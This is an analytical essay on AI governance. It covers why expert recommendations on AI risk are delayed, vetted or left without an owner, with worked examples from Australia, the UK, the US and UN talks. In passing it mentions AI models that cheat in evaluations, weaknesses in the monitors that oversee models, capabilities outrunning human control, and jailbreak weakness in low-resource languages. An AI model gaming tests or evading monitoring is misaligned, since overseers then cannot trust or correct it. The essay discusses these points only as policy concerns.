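On 13 October 2026 an Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI sent the Prime Minister an open letter of more than six pages with early recommendations. The inquiry asked the government to change copyright rules so that creators are paid and keep control of their work, invest in AI infrastructure, and oversee government systems more closely to reduce the risk of data breaches.

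The Prime Minister's office marked up a copy of an AI inquiry's letter, according to an AAP report in The Queenslander, *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The news agency had seen the document, on which a senior adviser had made multiple suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Independent senator David Pocock complained that the office had vetted the recommendations in advance and that the chair had had no time to consider changes. He said he was increasingly concerned that the committee's work was serving a political purpose.

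The co-chairs, Jo Briskey of the governing Labor Party and Jonno Duniam of the opposition Liberals, insisted that the committee was still working independently. Briskey described the work as "getting above politics" and said the members had reached consensus on the letter, although some disagreed with the overall approach.

Only a comparison of the draft, the adviser's notes and the final letter would show whether the suggestions changed anything. Duniam's defence of the process has some credibility, because an opposition senator gains little by letting a Labor adviser soften advice to a Labor prime minister. But it does not explain why the Prime Minister's office was commenting on recommendations addressed to the Prime Minister.

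Showing a draft to the people it concerns is often sensible, and auditors do it routinely. In the United States, GAO sends agencies its draft reports and normally prints their written comments in the published version, so readers can see what the agencies objected to. In the Australian case, the public learned of the comments only because a journalist saw them. If an adviser can privately remove recommendations that the government would refuse, the government can accept all the others and appear cooperative, with no refusals on the public record.

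### The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham

AISI's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter on Sunday 29 November 2026. On Monday afternoon Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and promised to release the rest. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Downing Street put the letter online the same day, about ten minutes after its press release.

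De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process would go, and did not know whether AI could come to build more capable AI without any human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Their main conclusion was that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, which could lead to significant harm. They said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain".

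The directors were firmer about safety research, writing that current techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They said no reliable evidence shows that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was "already under way" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026).

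Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

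Publication let people check the Prime Minister's account. A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed to the letter a statement that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript shows that these were Burnham's own words, spoken between the two passages he read from the letter. The directors had called the matter highly uncertain. If Burnham had only described the letter, nobody outside government could have separated his judgement from theirs.

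The letter also suited Burnham's plans, which probably helps explain its quick release. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the letter came on the Sunday, and on the Monday he proposed international principles for AI and announced a cabinet committee that he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, presents the letter as part of the same announcement and says he asked AISI to publish it. The directors may well have written it with publication in mind. A finding that embarrassed the government, such as one that a department had ignored AISI's advice, would be a harder test of its willingness to publish.

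AISI does publish without waiting for such an occasion. In July it posted research on models that cheat in evaluations and on weaknesses in the systems AI companies use to monitor their models. It has been less open with Parliament. In September a parliamentary committee on AI and the future of work complained, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, that its July request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date during recess, when members were unavailable. That may have been poor scheduling, but the committee said it needed the meeting to finish gathering evidence for its inquiry.

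### When secrecy is justified

NIST had a good reason to keep part of its 2024 report private. The testers had found 139 ways to misuse AI systems, and a full list with working examples would have shown anyone how to repeat them. Security researchers often tell the maker about a flaw, wait for a fixed period such as 90 days, and then publish. This works less well for Llama, because Meta lets people download the model and cannot repair copies they already have. For some flaws, even naming the affected system may reveal too much. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they did not name the algorithms.

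If an attack method is too dangerous to publish, an agency can usually remove it and release the rest of the report. NIST could have published how often attacks succeeded for each type of risk, and which parts of AI 600-1 needed rewriting, without printing any working prompts. The results by language are harder to publish safely, because a reader who learns that Llama's safeguards are weak in Telugu already knows most of what the attack requires.

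Officials may also need time to finish their work. In May 2011, during a deadly outbreak of E. coli, health officials in Hamburg wrongly announced that Spanish cucumbers were a source. By the time investigators traced the outbreak to sprouts from a German farm, Spanish growers had lost many of their customers. Waiting is also risky, because if the cucumbers had been responsible, more people could have died during a week of further checks. The need for time to check findings supports Bradley's caution in December 1986, a month after the discovery of BSE. That argument gets weaker with each month, and it does not apply to NIST's report, which the team had finished.

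Companies might also stop cooperating. AISI depends on their goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access to the most advanced models before release has been under threat. If AISI published a damaging result without notice, the company might refuse to send its next model, and then neither ministers nor the public would learn anything about it. AISI therefore has to accept some confidentiality to see the models at all, but this gives companies a say over what the public can read. At the Liaison Committee, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Those redactions may protect real secrets, but readers cannot judge that without seeing the missing text.

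Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, reads secret material to oversee Britain's intelligence agencies and publishes reports in which asterisks mark the cuts. The public therefore knows that something is missing and that the committee has read it. A similar committee could read AISI's confidential test results and press ministers for a response without giving attackers a working method or exposing a company's trade secrets.

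## Recommendations with no clear owner and too many approvals

Publishing a recommendation does not give anyone the job of carrying it out. The office that receives it may have no power over most of what the experts propose, while the office that does have that power may never have asked for advice. Even a willing office usually needs clearance, which means other offices must approve a document or decision before it goes forward. Each of those offices can stop or delay the proposal.

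### The Gladstone action plan

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who co-founded a small company, Gladstone AI, began briefing American officials on the risks of AI in 2021. Officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said other teams or departments were responsible for them, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late that year the brothers found an interested office, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already worked with other agencies on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

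In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, and the report's three authors talked to more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and other organisations. They delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later.

The bureau had asked a fairly narrow question, which the State Department could probably have settled by itself. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) answered a much broader one, proposing that the executive branch set up an observatory to monitor advanced AI, impose interim safety rules on developers, create an interagency task force to oversee those rules, and control the supply of advanced chips. Agencies would also agree on warning signs for AI incidents, write contingency plans, and fund safety research. Congress would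 create a regulator that could license AI development, and would make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law. Diplomats would then seek a treaty and an international agency to check that countries complied with it.

The best-known proposal was for the new regulator to sort AI models into tiers, partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and forbid companies to train models in the highest tier. Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) notes that the plan started that tier at 10²⁵ operations, while outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, which had already been on sale for a year, were about 2.1 × 10²⁵. A Gladstone author replied that the numbers were only examples and that the regulator would choose its own. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought readers would inevitably treat the numbers as proposals.

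The first page carries a disclaimer that the views in the report "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government. Contractors' reports often have one, and it let the department receive the plan without agreeing or disagreeing with any of it. The department did not answer Time's requests for comment, including one about whether the bureau had decided to monitor AI. The closest it has come to answering may be a reorganisation plan it published in 2025, which included a Bureau of Emerging Threats with AI in its remit.

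The State Department could have enacted very little of the plan alone.

| Proposal | Who could enact it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory for advanced AI | The President | The Commerce Department's testing centre does part of the work |
| Compulsory interim safeguards | The President and agencies, within existing law | The government reviews new models if developers agree |
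| Task force of several agencies | The President | President Trump created one in October 2026, with no compulsory safeguards to oversee |
| Controls on advanced chips | Mainly the Commerce Department | Commerce tightened its controls, then withdrew some of them |
| Warning signs and contingency plans | The President and agencies | No public framework on the scale proposed |
| Safety research and standards | Agencies, with money from Congress | Partly under way |
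| Limits on publishing model weights | Congress, or Commerce for some exports | The government supports publication |
| Licensing agency and new liability law | Congress | Congress has enacted neither |
| Treaty and international agency | The President, the Senate and other governments | Neither exists |

The interim safeguards came closest to adoption under President Biden. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report regularly on their training and safety tests. It had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order behind it. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order, "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" (White House, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*). It created a voluntary process for the government to review the national security risks of advanced models before release (Williams,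 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*).

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, reviewers had used that process on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The government therefore gets much of the information Gladstone wanted it to have, but a developer can decline to take part. The administration deliberately chose this voluntary approach. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September, the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

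Harris and colleagues also wanted the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers. The government has more or less answered this proposal, though not in a reply to Gladstone. In July 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that there was "not sufficient evidence" to justify restrictions, and advised the government to gather more evidence and keep the option open. A year later the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) went further. It says the release decision is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

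Nobody in the executive branch, including the office that had paid for the recommendations, could create a licensing agency backed by criminal penalties. That required legislation, so the authors had to take the recommendations to Congress themselves. Mark Beall left Gladstone AI to start a political action committee that aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. The company wrote a policy guide for Congress and described it as carrying forward the State Department plan.

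It is hard to say how much a better route would have helped. Greg Allen, a policy analyst in Washington, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without an outside shock, and he was right. Some of the proposals also deserved resistance. If Congress had written the sample numbers into law, companies could not have trained another GPT-4, a model that is now far behind the leaders. The authors wrote that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that experts needed to vet them.

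The plan seems to have lacked that vetting. The State Department could have sent the chip proposals to Commerce and the liability proposals to the congressional judiciary committees, and asked for their views. If it did, it has not told the public. A contract for expert advice could require the office that orders a report to name a recipient for each recommendation and publish any replies. Congress could still have ignored the proposals sent to it, but readers would know whether anyone had considered them.

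### Reporting of AI adverse events

A recommendation can also go to the top of a government and still have no owner. In November 2023 the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts, recommended improving the monitoring of emerging AI risks with a reporting system like the one medicine uses for adverse events, which are suspected harms from a drug or device. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report these events to a regulator, whose staff look for patterns that no single doctor would notice.

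NAIAC advised the President and the National AI Initiative Office, a small White House office that coordinated federal work on AI. Neither ran a reporting system or regulated AI products. Existing regulators could each have covered part of the field. The federal road safety agency, for example, had been collecting reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021, because it already regulated cars and could order manufacturers to report. No agency had similar authority over general-purpose AI models.

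The proposal also competed with many others. NIST's *NAIAC* lists 19 documents of recommendations that the committee issued between August 2023 and September 2024, on subjects from police use of AI to career training. The list points to archived copies from January 2025 because the originals were on a White House website that now presents President Trump's AI strategy.

No federal agency appears to have set up a general system. In 2024 members of Congress introduced bills to have NIST track AI security flaws and incidents, but Congress did not pass them. Since NAIAC advised the President, the one-year duty to respond probably applied, and a response would have been due around November 2024. There is no sign that one was published.

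The closest match came in October 2026, almost three years after the recommendation, when the White House instructed developers to disclose incidents. Nothing suggests that the idea came from NAIAC, and the summer's incidents are a more likely cause. The instruction is also narrower. Developers must report what they know about their own models, whereas an adverse event system would also take reports from the people and organisations that use AI products and suffer the harm.

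### The arithmetic of approvals

A recommendation can stall even after it reaches the right office. In 1966 a federal agency promised $23 million for projects in Oakland, California, that would create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed members of minority groups. Almost everyone involved supported the plan, but after three years it had produced very few jobs. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky looked for a cause other than opposition.

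They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each agreement has the same chance *p* of being reached and none affects the others, the chance of reaching all 70 is *p*⁷⁰.

| Chance of each approval | Chance of all 70 | Approvals needed to push the odds below half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 3% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |

A proposal can therefore fail even when each office that must approve it is very likely to say yes. Anyone who later looks for someone to blame will find one office that refused, and may conclude that it was unusually hostile when it was no more likely to refuse than the other 69.

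The calculation seems to prove too much, because governments do complete complicated programmes. Elinor Bowen took up this puzzle in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982). One of her answers was persistence. Officials who hear "no" can revise the proposal and ask again. Suppose each approval has a 95 per cent chance and officials may try twice. The chance of two refusals is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, so each approval now succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time. The chance of getting all 70 rises from 3 per cent to

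0.9975⁷⁰ = 0.84, or 84 per cent.

With three tries each, it is 99 per cent.

Bowen's other main answer was to bundle approvals. If officials can combine 70 approvals into ten packages, and each package has a 95 per cent chance of approval, the whole programme has a 60 per cent chance on the first try. With two tries for each package, it has a 98 per cent chance. The weak point is the assumption that a package is as easy to approve as a single item. A package may be easier to approve because each party gets something it wants, but one objectionable part can also get the whole package rejected.

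Officials can still get the proposal through by asking again after each refusal, but this takes time. If each request for one of the 70 approvals has a 95 per cent chance of success, they will meet between three and four refusals on average. If each refusal adds six months of redrafting and renegotiation, the programme will almost certainly go ahead, but nearly two years late. An outsider who checks after one year will find the proposal neither rejected nor carried out.

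A recommendation without an owner has nobody to notice a refusal, fix the problem and try again. Gladstone could lobby Congress because it was a company with a strong interest in the subject. A committee that moves on to its next report usually can't do the same.

Approvals are meant to stop bad proposals. Suppose each reviewer passes 95 per cent of good proposals and 70 per cent of bad ones. The first five reviews would stop 83 of every 100 bad proposals and 23 of every 100 good ones, which may be a fair exchange. The next five would stop only 14 more bad proposals, along with about 17 more good ones. The best number of approvals depends on how harmful the bad proposals are, but it is rarely as many as 70.

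### White House review of regulations

If Congress had created Gladstone's licensing agency, it would have had to write regulations to set the agency's thresholds. Most important American regulations need approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

President Clinton set out the modern process in Executive Order 12866 in 1993. An agency must send OIRA any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and also any rule that raises new legal or policy issues, interferes with another agency's work or changes the cost of certain federal programmes. A licensing rule for frontier AI would almost certainly raise new legal or policy issues. The agency normally needs OIRA's approval before it proposes the rule to the public and again before it issues the final version. Independent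 regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission were exempt until February 2025, when President Trump brought them into the process.

OIRA has 90 days to review a rule. The budget director can extend the review once, by up to 30 days. The head of the agency that wrote the rule can also ask for more time, and the order puts no limit on that extension. This seems meant to protect agencies that need to make changes, but agency heads generally work for the same President as OIRA and have little reason to refuse if the White House wants them to ask for an extension.

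Curtis Copeland measured the delays in a 2013 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements in government procedure. From 1994 to 2011, OIRA's average review took about 50 days, well within the 90-day limit. The average rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013, exceeding the 120 days allowed with a 30-day extension. Senior agency employees told Copeland that the delays were partly due to concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 election. They also described informal reviews in which OIRA staff discussed a draft before the agency formally submitted it. The official figures exclude that time, so they understate the delay.

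Silica is one of the worst examples. Workers who cut stone or concrete breathe in fine silica dust, which can cause lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable lung disease. In February 2011 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent OIRA a proposal to tighten the limit on exposure. OIRA took about two and a half years to review it, finishing in August 2013. OSHA issued the final rule in March 2016 and estimated that it would eventually prevent more than 600 deaths a year.

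Most of the delay, however, came before the review. The government's research institute on workplace safety recommended the same limit, 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, in 1974. The institute cannot impose limits, and OSHA took 37 years to send its proposal to the White House. OIRA's first review accounts for about 6 per cent of the 42 years between recommendation and rule. Faster approval would have helped, but OSHA had to make the rule a priority first.

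### Consensus in the autonomous weapons talks

A proposal can stall at even more points in international negotiations. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a human rights expert reporting to the United Nations, recommended that countries suspend the development and use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention until they agreed on rules. Governments began discussing these weapons the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers.

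The convention has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If each had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of consensus would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. In practice, most countries are not a serious obstacle, but a few with advanced weapons programmes have lasting reasons to object, which makes consensus even less likely.

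This limits what persistence can achieve. Asking again works when a refusal depends on a fixable detail, an overworked official or bad timing. Bowen's calculations give every new attempt the same chance of success as the last, but a government that wants to keep a type of weapon will probably refuse again for the same reason. Diplomats set up a formal expert group in 2016 and agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019, but the 2021 review conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026.

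The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Before the review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

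On 21 November the conference agreed to two more years of talks. The expert group will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it should be binding. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

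Thöni has a point, because the group now has a text to write and a deadline. But governments will need consensus again to adopt the result, and nothing in the new mandate makes American or Russian agreement more likely. The consensus rule also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Two governments opposed an immediate treaty mandate, with arguments that others could examine and dispute, but the official outcome was a deferral by all 128.

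Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. They would probably stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons at first too, and their absence would matter more because the United States and China lead in the technology these weapons depend on. The case for consensus is that an agreement including these countries would be worth much more, though after more than 12 years of talks it is fair to question how likely one is.

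### A single accountable official

In August 2026 Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, proposed a remedy for warnings that no one is responsible for acting on. Under her plan, described in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), AI companies' technical leaders would meet intelligence and security officials every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for deciding what to do next. That official could order more government tests, convene an emergency response and take the most serious risks to the President.

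Easterly argued that this would need no new agency or law. It would also do much of the early-warning work that Gladstone had proposed two and a half years earlier.

Such an official could apply both of Bowen's remedies to a recommendation. With the President's backing, the official could bundle approvals by getting several departments to settle their objections in one meeting, and could persist by calling another when one refuses. The public would also know whom to ask about a delay, and the official could not say that another team was responsible.

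The White House has moved some way in this direction. On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine the federal government's responsibility for it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The report should be ready around the end of January 2027. About three years after the Bletchley Park summit, the government was still working out who should be responsible for the problem.

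The force may not have a single head. Ruberry names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its two leaders. Curi describes Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, as a co-chair, and Clayton as the new AI "czar", an informal title for an official who coordinates policy across departments. Some members have encouraged a degree of government oversight, while others are wary of it. Kupor suggested that the force might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

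Dividing the work among agencies can be sensible, since a bank regulator understands banks better than a White House adviser does. It becomes a problem when no agency is responsible for a risk, as with harms from general-purpose models, or when the right agency is missing. CISA, which helps power companies, hospitals and other essential services defend their computers, has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worry the task force could struggle to work with those services without CISA.

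Clayton's main job came from an earlier attempt to make one person responsible. The commission on the September 11 attacks found that nobody was in charge of all the American intelligence agencies, and recommended a national intelligence director with control over their budgets and senior appointments. Congress created the post in 2004 but gave it weaker powers than the commission wanted, partly because the Defense Department wanted to keep control of its own agencies. Directors have had to rely heavily on persuasion and their standing with the President. An AI official who could order tests but had no say over departments' budgets and staff would be in a similar position.

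Even a powerful official would need Congress to create Gladstone's licensing agency and criminal penalties. New regulations would normally still have to go out for public comment and survive challenges in court. Foreign governments could ignore the official. The official also could not settle a disagreement that the President preferred to leave open. Kupor says that writing fixed rules now could have unintended consequences because knowledge of AI is changing so quickly. If the President shares that view, the official will have to carry out a policy of waiting.

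Making one person accountable can also add another approval step. If every serious warning has to pass through the same office, an official who is busy, mistaken or afraid of bad news can hold up all of them. Easterly's weekly schedule would help when the official is busy. When the official is mistaken or afraid and does not act, the experts would need permission to take the warning to somebody else, such as a congressional committee.

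The task force's first deadlines show what coordination can and cannot achieve without legal authority. On 3 December its chairs and AI company leaders agreed on dates for four central goals of September's accord, including the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A date and a named task are more than most of the recommendations in Gladstone's plan received. But the accord is nonbinding, so no court would treat a missed deadline as a breach. Kupor and other officials expect audits and direct reports to company boards to have serious consequences under securities law. Those consequences could put pressure on a company that misleads shareholders about its auditors' findings, but would put less on one that never hired auditors.

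## Waiting for more evidence

An official who has the power and all the approvals needed to act on a warning may still choose to wait. The experts could be wrong, and a mistaken policy can be expensive and hard to undo. Waiting is sometimes the better choice, and a useful wait can be short. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, asked experts for a report, and signed a different law a year later. But evidence is never complete, so an official who wants to avoid a decision can always ask for more.

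### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report is the second edition of a government-backed review of AI risk, with more than 100 expert contributors and advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

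Computing thresholds show how early action can go wrong. Some existing rules, like the tiers Gladstone proposed, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Waiting is also risky, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. In 2025, several companies added safeguards before release without waiting for proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

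Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not say which side of the dilemma is worse. Their warnings about acting too early and waiting too long appear in the same sentence, and officials can quote half of it to support either choice.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and its 40 members released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. They wrote that traditional policymaking "has not been able to keep pace" with the spread of AI, noting that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. They also put the dilemma more bluntly than Bengio and colleagues had, writing that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to use it.

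The panel nevertheless called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", because there are ways to get evidence sooner, such as more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. It also listed questions it could not yet answer with confidence, including how far AI raises the risk that a non-state group could cause a pandemic and whether existing methods of governing AI work in practice. The fear that early rules will fail also lacks good evidence, so the second gap weakens the case for waiting as well as the case for acting.

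At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to a United Nations transcript. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, would not make the same call. When a reporter asked why they had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists had to agree on them.

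That division of labour protects the panel's credibility, but governments still have to work out what "do not wait" requires. Guterres did not name a specific action, so a government could hold a consultation and say it had complied.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why waiting can have value even for a person who does not mind risk. Suppose a government is deciding whether to develop a wilderness. It can preserve the land now and develop it later, but it cannot undo development. If the government may learn more about the land's value, preserving it has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

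An official can apply the same idea to a warning. Acting costs *C*, whether or not the threat is real. The harm causes a loss of *L*. The threat is real with probability *p*, and a real threat has probability *h* of striking before the wait ends. Assume for now that the official knows by the end of the wait whether the threat is real, and that action prevents the harm completely.

An official who acts now pays *C*. An official who waits pays *L* if the threat is real and strikes first, which has probability *ph*. If the threat is real but has not struck, which has probability *p*(1 − *h*), the official acts and pays *C*. If the threat is not real, the official pays nothing. Acting now is therefore better when

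*C* < *phL* + *p*(1 − *h*)*C*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *C* is 10 and *L* is 200. If the official had to act now or never, acting would be right, because the expected harm is 0.1 × 200 = 20, twice the cost of acting. The chance to wait changes the answer. There is a 90 per cent chance that the threat is not real, and an official who waits to find out then saves the whole cost. The condition becomes

10 < 20*h* + (1 − *h*), so *h* must exceed 9 ÷ 19, or about 47 per cent.

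If the harm would cost 1,000, the condition is

10 < 100*h* + (1 − *h*), so *h* must exceed 9 ÷ 99, or about 9 per cent.

A large enough harm can therefore justify immediate action against a threat that is probably not real and would probably not strike soon. But *p* matters just as much as the size of the harm. If the harm would cost 10,000 but the chance that the threat is real is only 0.1 per cent, waiting is at least as good as acting, whatever the value of *h*. People who disagree about acting on AI warnings often disagree about *p* and *L*, and nobody has measured either for the most serious risks.

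### When the assumptions fail

Waiting does not always reveal the truth. Take the first example again, with a 20 per cent chance that a real threat strikes during the wait. If the wait settles the question, its expected cost is 4.8, less than half the cost of acting now. Suppose instead that the research is inconclusive and the official acts at the end anyway. The expected cost of waiting is then

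0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 10 = 13.8.

The official has taken a risk for several months or years and still has to pay for the policy, unless the harm came first. If the research has a probability *r* of settling the question, waiting costs 13.8 − 9*r* on average, so it is better than acting now only if *r* is more than about 42 per cent. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, "there is nothing to be gained by delay" when nothing can resolve the uncertainty.

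Action may also prevent only some of the harm. The less it would prevent, the stronger the case for waiting. But delay can make action less effective, for example because pollution builds up or a technology spreads, which strengthens the case for acting early.

*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) explains that a government has a reason to wait when it can't recover the money it would spend, but that irreparable damage is a reason to act. Which reason is stronger depends on how large the uncertainties are and how quickly research will resolve them.

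| Assumptions, with *p* = 0.1 and *C* = 10 | Acting now is better if *h* is above |
|---|---|
| *L* = 200 | 47% |
| *L* = 1,000 | 9% |
| *L* = 200, and action prevents half the harm | No value is high enough |
| *L* = 1,000, and action prevents half the harm | 18% |
| *L* = 200, and the government recovers half the cost if the threat is not real | 24% |
| *L* = 200, and action prevents all the harm now but only half after the wait | Acting now is better even at 0% |

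In the last row, the threat cannot strike during the wait. Waiting is still a mistake, because the official has a one in ten chance of both spending 10 on a late policy and suffering 100 in harm, an expected loss of 11.

While a government waits for more evidence about AI, developers can generally release a new model before officials have finished studying the last one. By contrast, regulators usually keep a new medicine off the market until they have evidence about it, so waiting does not expose patients to its side effects.

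*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates two ways of learning about a technology. People learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear, and by doing, because wider use shows what a technology does. Waiting delays the benefits of a good technology, but learning by doing can spread a dangerous one irreversibly. The paper proves that, in its model, society gets the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator caps how fast the technology can grow and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the cap later.

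Their proof assumes a regulator who can enforce the cap, and no government can enforce one on AI developers everywhere. But the proof does show that officials have options between full action and none. For example, a government could let developers expand access to a new kind of agent in stages and review incident reports before allowing the next stage.

### Carbon dioxide in 1979 and 1983

In July 1979, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, after the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences about carbon dioxide and climate. They estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, within a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Nicholls (2019) calls their report an example of good science and notes that its predictions succeeded over the next 40 years.

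Charney's group had been asked about the science and did not propose an energy policy. But in the report's foreword, the chair of the National Research Council's Climate Research Board explained that the ocean would slow the warming people could observe, and wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." By the time doubters had convincing evidence, much of the warming would be unavoidable.

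Congress asked for a broader study in 1980, and the Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee, chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg, delivered it in 1983. Its report, *Changing climate*, covered emissions, agriculture and sea level, and compared the risks with the costs of reducing them. The committee also wanted Charney's estimate reviewed. In *Effects on Climate*, Smagorinsky describes leading the panel that reviewed it in 1982 and kept the same range.

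The two reports agreed on the central finding, but the 1983 committee also recommended spending the next few years on research. It saw reason for concern but thought the evidence did not yet justify moving away from fossil fuels. It did not set a date for reconsidering the decision.

Experts had advised more research before. In the National Academies' *Energy and Climate* (1977), another panel said its results should lead "neither to panic nor to complacency" and urged scientists to resolve the remaining uncertainties. The panel thought the world might have to reverse the growth in fossil fuel use if later work supported its warning. Charney's and Smagorinsky's groups both supported it, but nobody had agreed in advance how much support would justify that change.

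The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that Nierenberg's summary followed the committee's economists and played down its physical scientists' concerns. His defenders reply that the members accepted the summary and that it matched mainstream opinion at the time. Both sides could be partly right, since a committee can honestly agree to wait and still give too little weight to the harm that waiting could cause.

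Research took decades to narrow the estimate of how much the climate would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In 2013, 30 years after Nierenberg's report, the UN's climate panel still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. Scientists learned other important things in the meantime, including that human influence on the climate was already detectable. But an official who decided in 1983 to wait for a much more precise estimate would have waited 38 years, while annual emissions from fossil fuels roughly doubled.

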